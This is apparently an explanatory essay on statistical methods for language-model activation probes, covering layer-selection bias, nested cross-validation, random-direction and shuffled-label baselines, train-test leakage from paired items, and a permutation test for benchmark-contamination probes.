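To measure how much choosing the best layer raised its score, researchers choose the layer on one set of data and score it on another. A permutation test doesn't measure this increase. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) chose layers on separate data for probes that detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. In their paper, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, the scores changed by no more than 0.010.

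Lee and colleagues ran three open models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on three collections of answers already labelled as factual or hallucinated: 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA, 5,848 from FaithDial and 20,000 from HaluEval-Dialogue. None of the answers were written by the models being tested. At each layer, a logistic regression probe with a strong penalty on large weights took the activation at the last token as input.

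The best layer depended on the model and sometimes on the data. It was layer 18 for Qwen2.5-7B on all three collections, but layer 14, 13 or 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a method called LayerMix, which combines several layers:

1. Score every layer by five-fold cross-validation on the training data.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest scores.
3. Fit a separate probe at each of these layers, using all the training data.
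4. For a new example, average the five predicted probabilities.

The five layers are usually adjacent. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, they were layers 17 to 21, and each scored above 0.93. The table compares LayerMix's results with those of simpler rules, averaged over the three models.

| Rule | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Mean AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
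| Best single layer, chosen afterwards | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Average of all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Layer three quarters of the way up | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.936 | 0.934 |
| Last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Random layer | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| Layer one quarter of the way up | 0.855 | 0.941 | 0.934 | 0.910 |

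LayerMix's lead of 0.002 over the best single layer is negligible, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. But the single layer had an advantage because it was chosen for having the highest test score, and LayerMix matched it using only training data.

### Nested cross-validation on thirty statements

A researcher who cross-validates a probe at every layer and reports the best result uses the same examples to choose the layer and to score it. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the layer in an inner loop and scoring it on examples held out in the outer loop.

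Suppose a researcher has fifteen contrast pairs (thirty statements) and three candidate layers: 10, 14 and 18.

1. Divide the pairs into five outer folds of three pairs each, and set one fold aside.
2. Divide the other twelve pairs into three inner folds of four pairs. At each layer, fit a probe on two inner folds and score it on the third. Do this three times, so that each inner fold serves once as the test, and average the scores.
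3. Choose the layer with the highest average.
4. Fit a new probe at that layer on all twelve pairs, and score it on the six statements set aside.
5. Repeat the process for the other four outer folds, and average the five final scores.

The results might look like this:

| Outer fold set aside | Layer chosen | Its inner score | Score on the six statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 14 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
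| 2 | 14 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 14 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The winning inner scores average 0.87 and the final scores average 0.82. The researcher should report 0.82, because each final score comes from statements that were not used to choose its layer. The procedure takes 50 probe fits, or 440 with 29 candidate layers.

The 0.82 is the score for the procedure of choosing a layer and fitting a probe there, not for a probe at layer 14. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on vetting updates to clinical models, draws the same distinction. Claiming that the model represents truth at layer 14 would require more evidence, since the procedure chose other layers in two of the five folds.

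Lee and colleagues used five outer folds and three inner ones, as in this example, and compared the results with those from ordinary five-fold cross-validation. The two differed by at most 0.010 in every combination of model and dataset.

Nested cross-validation protects only the choices made in the inner loop. Jalal-Kamali used it to set the penalty strength of the probes that predicted clarifying questions, but the peak of 0.866 was still the best of the outer scores. *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026), a study of how hard code is to understand, chose settings separately for each of ten outer folds but then tested every winning setting on all ten. Each setting was therefore scored mostly on folds that had been used to choose it.

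To measure selection bias, a study also has to compare the nested score with the best score from an ordinary search. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) instead compares nested scores with those of a probe fixed at eight dimensions. It reports a bias of +0.005 for one model and −0.026 for another, and concludes that tuning did not inflate its results. The negative figure may just mean that eight dimensions worked slightly worse than the number the inner loop chose.

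### Why the bias was so small

Lee and colleagues computed each score on thousands of examples. If half of the TruthfulQA examples are hallucinated, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.004 for an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.058 for ten examples per class. The highest-scoring of five equally good, independent layers would score about 1.16 standard errors too high on average, or less than 0.005 on TruthfulQA.

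*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how this inflation changes with sample size, using tabular data rather than activations. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised the AUROC by 0.137 with 50 examples, 0.084 with 200, 0.056 with 1,000 and 0.005 with 10,000, a size available only in the larger datasets. Choosing the best model configuration on the test data raised it by 0.115 with 50 examples and still by 0.039 with 10,000. Roth attributes the remaining 0.039 to real differences in quality between configurations, because the baseline was a configuration picked at random. Layers also differ in quality, so the gap between the best layer and an average one overstates the selection bias.

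Layer-selection bias also tends to be smaller when many adjacent layers perform well, because neighbouring layers tend to rank the examples alike and chance rarely lifts one far above the rest. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which probes models for signs that a question lacks necessary information, reports AUROCs between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer after the embeddings in four models. Any of these layers, fixed in advance, would have come within 0.05 of the best. On subject areas left out of the fit set, AUROC peaked over a narrow range of layers, and the paper describes those best-layer scores as upper bounds.

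Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found a similarly small bias with less data. They asked 16 models about the spelling of words, such as a word's last letter, with 800 examples per task. A probe on the best of 12 layers was 0.001 to 0.019 more accurate than one on a layer chosen using other folds. The bias was not larger in deeper models, perhaps because they probed 12 layers in every model.

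A large number of examples can come from very few sources. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) probed models trained on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Choosing the layer on the test set instead of a validation set raised the score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an earlier layer seemed to beat the last layer, but the layer chosen on validation data did worse than the last. One test set had 159 recordings from only four people, so a layer that happened to suit those four would seem to work well in general. Some of the 0.034 may be a real loss of performance, because choosing a layer on validation recordings from other people can result in the wrong choice.

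More data doesn't fix the confidence interval around the best score, because the interval narrows as the bias shrinks. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026), a study of clinical risk scores, examined choices among 20 candidates. The bias left after a standard correction stayed at 1.5 to 1.7 standard errors as the sample grew from 600 to 2,000. *PRISM* (2026), which studies models that call external tools, warns that its intervals for each layer don't account for choosing among layers, and it doesn't use its final test data to make that choice.

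Choosing the layer without bias also doesn't make a probe work on different material. Lee and colleagues took the difference-of-means direction from the ready-made TruthfulQA answers and tested it on 817 answers that Qwen wrote. It scored 0.477, slightly worse than chance, which is a much bigger problem than a selection bias of 0.010.

### Fixing a layer in advance

A researcher who fixes the layer before seeing any scores can use all the remaining data to fit and test one probe, but may choose a poor layer. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the middle layer scored only 0.011 below the best on average, but it isn't always a safe choice. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) looked for social bias in two small models and found that the best layer was the first or second in five of eight cases. The last layer was never the best, and its AUROC was between 0.009 and 0.060 below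 that of the best layer.

Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, fixed a layer first and checked the others later. They gave a 28-layer reasoning model 200 competition mathematics problems. On about 76 of them, the model was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit. To predict this early, Oladri and colleagues probed layer 16, a mid-depth default, at nine points between 50 and 300 tokens. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.561 to 0.615 and was on average 0.035 higher than that of a classifier that used only signs such as repeated phrases (p = 0.063).

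They then swept all 28 layers at token 150. Layer 20 scored highest, at 0.608, with layer 21 at 0.606. So using the default layer had lowered their score at that token by at most 0.05, and possibly not at all. With 124 problems in one class and 76 in the other, the best of 28 independent layers with no signal would average about 0.585. They also flipped scores below 0.5, which raises that average to about 0.60. Real layers are not independent, which lowers both figures, but 200 problems are too few to establish that layer 20 is better than layer 16.

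### Scoring a test set once

Another option is to split the data into three parts, one to fit the probes, one to choose among them (the validation set) and one to score the chosen probe (the test set). Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (*LLMs Encode Their Failures*, 2026) did this with probes that predict, before a model starts to answer, whether it will solve a problem. They chose the layer, token position and penalty strength on the validation set and used the test set only once, for the final score.

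MATH, a collection of competition problems, supplied 6,000 problems for fitting, 1,500 for validation and 5,000 for testing. Across five combinations of model and reasoning level, the test score ranged from 0.054 below the validation score to 0.010 above it. On AIME, a harder competition, the test set had only 30 problems, and all five test scores were lower than the validation scores, by between 0.047 and 0.475.

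The largest fall, from 0.761 to 0.286, was for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning level. The model solved 28 of the 30 test problems, so the AUROC depended on where the probe ranked two failures. An uninformative probe's AUROC would have a standard deviation of 0.21 on such a test. Scoring the test set only once avoided selection bias, but two failures were too few for a precise estimate. The model solved 96% of earlier AIME problems, so the 149 in the validation set probably included five or six failures, far too few to choose reliably among hundreds of combinations of settings.

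### Holding out a random seed

When software generates the trials, a researcher can choose the layer on trials from some random seeds and score it on trials from another seed. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the activations of one sentence out of nine and asked the model which sentence they had altered. They also trained a probe to answer the same question. Three seeds determined the passages and vectors. For some results, they chose the settings on two seeds, scored them on the third and repeated this for each seed. In an untrained model, they chose layer 60 of 64 in all three rounds, and the probe found the right sentence 30.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% with shuffled labels.

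This works only if each seed produces new trials. If the seed changed only the probe's starting weights, the layer would still be chosen and scored on the same prompts. Even with new trials, data from each seed helped determine the settings for the other two, so Rubin and colleagues warn against treating the three scores as independent experiments. A researcher with a few handwritten prompts can't get new trials by changing the seed.

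Rubin and colleagues also disclose that they chose the setting for their main result after looking at the full sweep. The fully trained model named the right sentence 89.6% of the time when they altered the sentence at layer 0, the setting they chose, and 37.7% of the time when they altered it at layer 6. Chance can't explain a gap of 52 points over 120 passages, so the choice probably added little bias. But because they chose the setting after seeing the results, 89.6% is close to the best case.

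### Averaging over layers

Averaging the probes from every layer requires no layer selection, but weak layers lower the score. On TruthfulQA, the average scored 0.916, below the middle layer's 0.924. LayerMix drops the weak layers, so it needs enough data to identify them.

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance themes, learns a weight for each layer by fitting one classifier per layer and then a logistic regression on their scores, all within nested cross-validation. This stacking slightly lowered scores, though Roth had expected it to inflate them. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method has to learn 31 weights, which is many to estimate from a few dozen prompts. Lee and colleagues' full logistic regression probes also did relatively poorly with little data, losing to a method restricted to three dimensions when there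 were 200 or fewer labelled examples.

### What to do with forty prompts

Suppose a researcher has forty prompts, twenty per class, and uses twenty to fit probes, ten to choose a layer and ten to score it. With five prompts per class for choosing the layer, one with a true AUROC of 0.65 will outscore one with 0.80 about a quarter of the time, if their errors are independent. Even if the researcher picks the better layer, a test on ten prompts will detect its signal only about 45% of the time.

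Choosing the layer on a validation split keeps the test score unbiased for whichever layer is picked, but a split too small to rank the layers adds noise. Jeon and colleagues saw this noise when they ran one comparison twice. Near-tied validation scores led to different layers, and the apparent benefit of training the model was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other. Fixing the layer in advance also keeps the test score unbiased, and it frees ten prompts for fitting or testing.

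If the question is only whether any layer separates the classes, a max-statistic test on all forty prompts is better than splitting them. Suppose 29 layers behave like eight independent ones, as they roughly did in Vicidomini's study, and cross-validated scores vary about as much as ordinary test scores. The threshold is then an AUROC of about 0.73, and a layer with a true AUROC of 0.80 passes about 84% of the time. If the true AUROC is 0.65, both designs have less than 20% power, and the researcher needs more prompts.

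A researcher who also needs an unbiased score can run nested cross-validation, which tests a probe on all forty prompts. Repeating the whole nested procedure on shuffled labels gives a p-value for that score. With 29 layers and 200 shuffles, that takes about 88,000 fits, which is manageable for probes this small. None of these methods can find a good layer if the signal is too weak, and no rule for choosing a layer worked for one probe for knowledge conflicts.

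## A knowledge-conflict probe compared with random directions

Choosing a layer on separate data worked for hallucination probes because both datasets were of the same kind. Yen instead fitted a probe on one kind of conflict between a text and a model's memory, then tested it on another. The layer that looked best on the first kind scored only 0.63 in the stricter of two tests on the second. Another layer reached 0.98, but a few random directions at that layer also scored above 0.9.

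The study mentioned earlier for its rare overrides concerns a step in automatic fact-checking. Many fact-checkers use a language model to split a passage into short claims, then check each claim separately. If the passage gives an altered year and the model restores the true one, the claim contradicts the passage, and the fact-checker may miss the error.

A similar failure occurs in question answering when a model reads a passage that contradicts what it learned in training and answers from memory instead. Yen wanted to know whether the two failures share an internal mechanism. If they do, a probe fitted only on the question-answering failure should also detect the other one.

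### The probe and its two tests

The probes' training data came from NQ-Swap, a collection of questions with accompanying passages. Each example has a version in which a wrong answer replaces the right one in the passage, and a version without this conflict. Yen ran Qwen2.5-7B on these prompts, saved 852 activations at the final token, and fitted a logistic regression probe at each layer. The model then split biographies of famous people into claims. About half of the biographies had one altered year. Yen applied the probes to the last token of each claim without refitting them.

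The first test compared 67 claims that contradicted their source with claims that their source supported. Nearly all of the 67 came from biographies with an altered year, but the supported claims also came from a second set of biographies, written in vague language and split under a different instruction. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the type of biography. The second test removed this clue by using only altered biographies and a single instruction. It compared 108 overrides, in which the model restored the true year, with 62 copies, in which it kept the altered year.

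Over layers 8 to 28, the best scores were 0.94 on the first test and 0.98 on the second, both at layer 28, the last layer. The table also gives the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded on the second test.

| Layer | Conflict vs. legitimate | Override vs. copy | Top 2.5% of random directions, override vs. copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 19 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
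| 20 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 23 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 28 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Scores on the second test ranged from 0.53 to 0.98 within these layers and fell as low as 0.28 at layer 13. They also jumped from 0.60 to 0.91 and back to 0.63 over three consecutive layers. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so these jumps are a reason to doubt that the probe found one signal that persists through the model.

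### What random directions scored

Yen scored 1,000 random directions on the same claims at every layer. At layer 28, the middle 95% of them scored between 0.09 and 0.91 on overrides against copies. The small number of claims explains little of that range. If a direction's scores were unrelated to the labels, the standard deviation from chance with groups of 108 and 62 claims would be 0.046, and 95% of scores would fall between 0.41 and 0.59.

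Most of the probe's scores fall within the range of the random directions. Before any correction for the number of layers, the probe scored above the 97.5th percentile of random directions at layers 18 and 28 on the first test and only at layer 28 on the second. Without this control, the score of 0.91 at layer 19 would have looked impressive, and a researcher could have read the scores of 0.22 and 0.18 at layers 8 and 11 on the first test as a reversed representation of conflict.

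The probe's scores were also stable. Yen had the model split the altered biographies again five times with some randomness in its wording, and the score at a given layer had a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.025. This shows the measurement is repeatable, but a random direction's score would be repeatable too. A narrow confidence interval from resampling the claims has the same limitation, because the direction stays fixed.

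### Why arbitrary directions separate the classes

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the line between two class averages, so it captures very little of the difference between the classes. But it may also capture very little of the variation within each class, and the AUROC depends on the ratio of the two.

Noël works out the typical ratio. Let δ be the vector from one class average to the other, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations within a class, and *d* the number of dimensions. Along a random direction of length 1, the squared gap between the classes averages |δ|²/*d*. The variance within a class averages tr(Σ)/*d*, where tr(Σ) is the total variance over all axes. The *d* cancels. If *s* is the gap divided by the standard deviation, then

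*s*² ≈ |δ|² / tr(Σ), and AUROC = Φ(*s*/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the class averages lie 4 standard deviations apart, so the best direction scores 0.998. If the activations have a variance of 1 along each of 4,096 axes, the total variance is 4,096 and *s* is typically 4/64, or about 0.06. On unlimited test data, 95% of random directions then score between 0.47 and 0.53. If the gap and all the variation instead lie along 16 of those axes, the total variance is 16, *s* is typically 1, and 95% of random directions score between 0.09 and 0.91. Yen measured the same range at layer 28, although other combinations of gap and number of axes would also produce it.

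Yen suggests that strongly varying directions separate the claims but has not tested this. Probes fitted directly on the claims show that the classes are far apart. They scored between 0.98 and 1.00 at every layer when separating overrides from copies, with each person's claims kept in one fold. They also scored 1.00 when they only had to separate legitimate claims about altered biographies from legitimate claims about vague ones.

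The formula predicts only the rough size of the effect. On the evaluation-awareness test set, Noël calculated an average AUROC of 0.570 for an arbitrary direction at one layer and measured 0.599. But the ratio |δ|²/tr(Σ) varied by a factor of 8.2 between models, while the measured scores stayed between 0.593 and 0.605. One likely reason is that the formula assumes both classes have the same spread.

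*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) had already found that one dimension of the activations in the final layer of XLNet, a 2019 language model, had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. A large average alone doesn't affect the AUROC, since it adds the same amount to every score. But a dimension that varies strongly from prompt to prompt can largely determine the scores along almost any direction.

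Cancer researchers met the same problem with gene activity. They often support a theory about breast cancer by showing that a related set of genes predicts how long patients survive. Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, found that more than 90% of random sets of over 100 genes also predicted survival at p < 0.05. A set of genes related to laughter after meals predicted it too. Of 47 published sets, 28 were not significantly better than random sets of the same size. The activity of more than half of all genes correlated with how fast the cells were dividing, and adjusting for this removed almost all of the predictive power. Venet and colleagues concluded that the useful test is whether a gene set predicts survival better than random genes do.

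Random directions don't always do this well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* scored ten per layer on 100 evaluation prompts and 100 ordinary ones, and the scores stayed close to 0.5 in all six models. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), ten random directions averaged 0.476 on 120 test items, with a standard deviation of 0.102, while the probe scored 0.814 at its best layer. The average isn't very informative, because a direction and its reverse are equally likely to be drawn and their scores add up to 1. The standard deviation is more informative, and it is about twice what scores unrelated to the class labels would give if the classes were equal in size. With ten random directions, the p-value also can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09.

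### Three ways to draw a random direction

For the formal test, Yen drew 2,000 new directions from each of three distributions and applied the Holm correction over the 21 layers. The first distribution was isotropic, meaning all directions were equally likely. The other two matched the covariance of real activations, one from NQ-Swap and the other from the claims.

A covariance-matched direction tends to give more weight to the axes along which the activations vary most. Suppose the activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. With an isotropic direction, the first axis typically contributes ten times as much to the variation in scores as the second. A covariance-matched direction typically also weights the first axis ten times as heavily, so that axis contributes a hundred times as much. If the classes differ along the high-variance axes, matched directions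 will separate them better than isotropic ones.

| Random directions | Adjusted p at layer 28, conflict vs. legitimate | Adjusted p at layer 28, override vs. copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isotropic | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Covariance of NQ-Swap | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Covariance of the claims | 0.19 | 0.15 |

No other layer was significant under any of the three. Layer 18, which had scored 0.90 on the first test, had an uncorrected p-value of 0.046 against isotropic directions and an adjusted p-value of 0.93.

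The last family of random directions may be too strict a comparison. Activations for the claims vary partly because some claims are overrides and others are copies, so their covariance includes the difference under test. Directions drawn from that covariance tend to align with the difference, which makes them hard to outperform even for a probe that detects real conflict. Using the covariance within each class would avoid this. The NQ-Swap covariance doesn't have this problem, but it may miss axes that matter only in the claims.

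Studies that push activations along a direction and measure how much the model's output changes had already found isotropic directions too weak a baseline. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reexamined the errors of sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned directions. These errors had seemed to change GPT-2's output far more than random changes of the same size. Most of that gap disappeared when they replaced isotropic directions with the difference between two random points that had the covariance of real activations. The difference between two real activations had nearly the same effect.

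*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) builds a similar baseline by subtracting activations for pairs of prompts with no concept in common, and calls it its most stringent non-feature baseline. A researcher with a difference-of-means probe could make such directions from the prompts they already have.

When a study reports only its best layer, drawing an independent random direction at each layer makes the best random score too high. Real probe directions at neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so the search over random directions gets more independent tries than the search over real ones. Noël tried to prevent this by making each random direction resemble the one at the previous layer. Across more distant layers, the random directions still diverged faster than the real ones, so Noël relied mainly on directions built from shuffled labels. Yen's test avoids the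 problem by comparing each layer separately.

### Three nulls and three questions

Yen also ran a max-statistic test, shuffling the labels of the claims 2,000 times and recording the best score over all layers each time. It gave p = 0.0005 on both contrasts, the lowest value possible with 2,000 shuffles. This is compatible with the weaker results against random directions, because the max-statistic test randomises the labels rather than the direction.

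| What Yen randomised | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels of the claims | Are the probe's scores related to the labels at any layer? | Yes, p = 0.0005 |
| The direction | Does the probe separate the claims better than an arbitrary direction? | Only at layer 28, against two of three families |
| Labels in the NQ-Swap fit set | Does the probe do better because it learned which examples contained a conflict? | Too few shuffles to tell |

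Shuffling the claims' labels keeps the direction fixed and breaks any link between the scores and the classes. A probe passes this test if it separates the classes for any reason, including one unrelated to conflict. In the example with 16 axes, about three-quarters of random directions would pass at a single layer with 108 overrides and 62 copies. Vicidomini's permutation test on the truth axis also checked only whether the scores were related to the labels.

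Refitting the probe on shuffled NQ-Swap labels comes closest to testing Yen's original question, because the refitted probes differ from the real one only in what they could learn about conflict. In an initial run with 30 shuffles, the real probe beat the range of the shuffled-label probes at five layers on the first test and four on the second. However, 30 shuffles are too few to locate the top 2.5% reliably, and the formal test, which used 100, could not give an adjusted p-value below 0.21.

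With 419 shuffles, a layer that beat every shuffled probe would just have reached 0.05. A max-statistic test would have needed far fewer shuffles. All the comparisons with null probes took about an hour and a half on an ordinary processor, so a few hundred more shuffles would probably have been feasible.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) used enough random directions to correct for multiple tests. It tested whether deleting a direction harms a model more than deleting a random one. It used 500 random directions and ran eight main tests, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.002, or 0.016 after multiplying by eight. All the corrected values were 0.02 or below.

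A p-value at its minimum also doesn't show how large an effect is. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) used 100 random direction pairs and a measure that averages about zero for random directions. Two results for Llama-3.1-8B both had the lowest possible p-value, 0.010. One result was 0.601, with 95% of random results between −0.075 and 0.075. The other was 0.138, with 95% of random results between −0.080 and 0.052. Reporting this range beside the result and its p-value shows how far the result is from what random directions produce.

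### What remains at layer 28

Before comparing the probe with random directions and shuffled labels, Yen decided to claim that most layers carry a signal of conflict only if the probe beat these nulls at half or more of the layers (at least 11 of 21). It beat neither null at more than five layers, even without correction, so Yen dropped the claim. Without a criterion fixed in advance, Yen could easily have reported layer 28 as the place where the model represents conflict.

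The layer 28 result may still reflect a real signal. Yen tested the probe on claims from the vague biographies, where the passage didn't contradict the model's memory. At layer 28, the probe scored only 0.665 at separating 157 claims that added remembered details from 308 that restated the text. The 0.98 therefore doesn't seem to come simply from telling remembered content from copied content, although the two sets of claims also differed in other ways.

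But the probe also scored 0.76 at this layer when separating legitimate claims about altered biographies from those about vague ones, a difference that involves no conflict. The last layer also comes just before the model predicts the next token, and Yen did not test whether the probe was detecting that prediction. A new experiment restricted to layer 28 would need no correction for searching across layers. The uncorrected p-values at that layer were below 0.01 even against the strictest family of random directions, so a result of the same size would be significant against all three families.

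Yen's two rules for choosing a layer both selected layer 20 rather than layer 28. One rule picked the layer with the highest held-out accuracy on NQ-Swap, and the other picked the layer with the highest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. Over 20 splits of the NQ-Swap data, accuracy averaged 0.88 at layer 20 and 0.82 at layer 28. These rules don't bias the score on the claims, but they select a layer for a different task.

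### Pairs split between fit set and test set

Layer 20 came from applying the rules to a faulty split of the NQ-Swap data. The original code divided the 852 activations at random, so the conflict version of an example could be in the fit set and the other version in the test set. Vicidomini had kept sentence pairs together to avoid this, because a probe that has memorised one version gives the other the same label, which is wrong. At layer 8, held-out accuracy was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. When Yen kept both versions of each example together, accuracy there rose to 0.56.

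The same mistake can also raise a score, depending on how the related items are labelled. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the paper, in which the mistake distorted scores in both directions. The task was to tell from a model's activations which of two replies a person had preferred. One probe used the difference between the two replies' activations. Each pair supplied this difference twice, once as it was and once with its sign and label reversed. A probe that had fitted one copy automatically got the other right, and it scored 84.5%. The score fell to about 61% when both copies were kept on the same side of the train-test split.

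A second probe in the same study judged one reply at a time. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the same pair, which had the opposite label, was in the fit set. The probe was right 21.75% of the time, compared with 54.9% after the correction. The earlier version cited the low score as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies. Kirin recommends counting the pairs that have one reply in the fit set and the other in the test set. The count should be zero.

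### Tokens, claims and people

Items can be related without coming in pairs. Bogdan, a psychologist who works on interpretability, showed how strongly activations from the same response resemble each other. He had a small reasoning model answer 50 multiple-choice questions and saved the layer 10 activation of every token, more than 10,000 in all. He then trained a logistic regression probe to identify which of the 50 responses each token came from. It was right more than 90% of the time on held-out tokens, while guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The accuracy was so high that he wondered about an error, but a different type of classifier still reached 65%.

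Suppose a researcher wants to predict from each token whether the model's final answer will be correct. If tokens from one response are in both the fit set and the test set, the probe can predict the label from features specific to that response, without learning anything about correctness. Keeping each response in a single fold prevents this. The sample size for judging how well the probe works on new questions is then closer to 50 than to 10,000.

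If each group has *m* items and any two items in a group have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation for the effective number of items is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With ten answers to each of 50 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 answers count as about 91 independent ones. Collecting more answers to the same questions could never raise this above 100.

Confidence intervals can account for this by resampling groups. A clustered bootstrap draws people at random with replacement, includes all the claims about each person drawn, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. Yen used this method, but it made little difference because the 67 conflict claims concerned 63 different people. At layer 20, in a version of the probe fitted with the original split, the interval was 0.866 to 0.939 with clustering and 0.863 to 0.940 without. Kirin's companion paper, *Operational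 Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), similarly resamples questions because its probes score several answers to each one.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of why models name the wrong scientist, measures how phrases in a question affect the answer. Its data have three levels, with 2,204 phrases in 1,066 questions about overlapping groups of people. It averages the effects within each question, then within each group of people, and gives every group equal weight. It then bootstraps by resampling the groups. A permutation test must also shuffle whole groups when all the items in a group share a label, as the tokens of one response do. Shuffling single tokens would make the null distribution far too narrow.

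## A contamination probe whose permutation test was too lenient

A permutation test assumes that, if there is no effect, every shuffled labelling is as likely as the real one. This assumption fails when items are grouped, like the tokens of one response, and when the two classes of text differ for a reason unrelated to the effect. The second problem is common in studies of benchmark contamination. A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data, so the model's score partly reflects memory.

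In *Excess Separability*, published in August 2026, Braun built a probe for contamination and a permutation test that corrects for differences between the texts. On real models, the correction varied more by chance than the shuffled scores did. The test was too lenient because it treated the correction as exact.

Braun wanted to improve on a probe from *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which distinguished texts in a model's training data from other texts. On WikiMIA, a public test collection, the probe had an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.655 for the best rival method. On a model that had seen some questions once and others twice, with comparison questions from the same benchmarks, its AUROCs were only 0.540 and 0.519.

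### Exchangeability

Items are exchangeable if shuffling their labels would not change the probability of the data. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes permutation tests as tests of exchangeability. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the two sets differ in some way, but not necessarily because the model remembers one of them.

WikiMIA's seen texts are Wikipedia articles about events before 2017, and its unseen texts are articles from 2023 onwards. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) separated the two sets without using a language model. At a false-positive rate of 5%, a rule that looked only for dates identified 52.3% of the seen articles, and a classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%. The best published method that used a language model identified 43.2%.

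Even texts posted a month apart can differ in wording. Das and colleagues found that research papers posted in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a tag for a conference with a March deadline. A permutation test on sets split by date would correctly reject exchangeability, but the rejection would not show that the model remembered the older texts.

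Random assignment avoids the problem. If a researcher trains a model on a random half of a question set and withholds the rest, the halves differ only by chance. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) similarly recommends that people who publish data choose the text they release at random from a set of candidates and keep the rest for comparison, instead of searching for comparable texts afterwards. Most existing benchmarks have no such withheld set.

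Without random assignment, researchers can still check whether a classifier that uses only the text can separate the sets. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, obtained an AUROC of 0.95 when the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, and 0.48 to 0.54 when they were random halves of one collection. Because a score near 0.5 can also result from a small sample, they also applied a stricter rule that required the upper end of the confidence interval to be no higher than 0.55. With ten items per class, an interval centred on 0.5 would extend to about 0.76, so a very small study can't establish exchangeability this way.

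### Probe accuracy over depth

Braun's method compares suspect items, which may be in the model's training data, with reference items that probably are not. At each layer, the method trains a ridge regression probe to tell the two sets apart, using the activation at the end of the question, before any answer. A probe that used activations from the answer could separate the sets by detecting whether the model answered correctly, which would add no information beyond the inflated benchmark score.

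The probe can still use differences in wording. Braun therefore fits a second probe to surface features, such as text length, punctuation and short sequences of characters. A simple measure of contamination is the best layer's accuracy minus the surface probe's. In simulations with no contamination, this measure's false-positive rate depended on how many surface features the researcher included.

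| Surface features | Surface probe's accuracy | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 96 | 0.652 | 0.03 |
| 400 | 0.609 | 0.53 |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 0.99 |

Adding features gives the surface probe more weights to estimate from the same items, so its accuracy on held-out items falls and the activation probe looks better by comparison. Shuffling the labels doesn't reproduce this bias, because both probes then perform at chance and the gap disappears.

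Braun avoided the bias by testing how accuracy changes with depth. The new statistic is a weighted sum of the layer accuracies, with weights that rise with depth. For example, accuracies of 0.55, 0.57 and 0.60 with weights of −1, 0 and 1 give 0.05. The weights add up to zero, so subtracting the same surface score from every layer doesn't change the result. In the same simulations, this depth contrast had a false-positive rate of at most 0.025.

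The contrast detects memory only if it becomes easier to read at later layers, and it assumes that surface differences do not. When surface differences became 50% easier to read with depth in one simulation, the false-positive rate rose to 0.72. Braun therefore added a correction, which estimates how surface differences alone change with depth:

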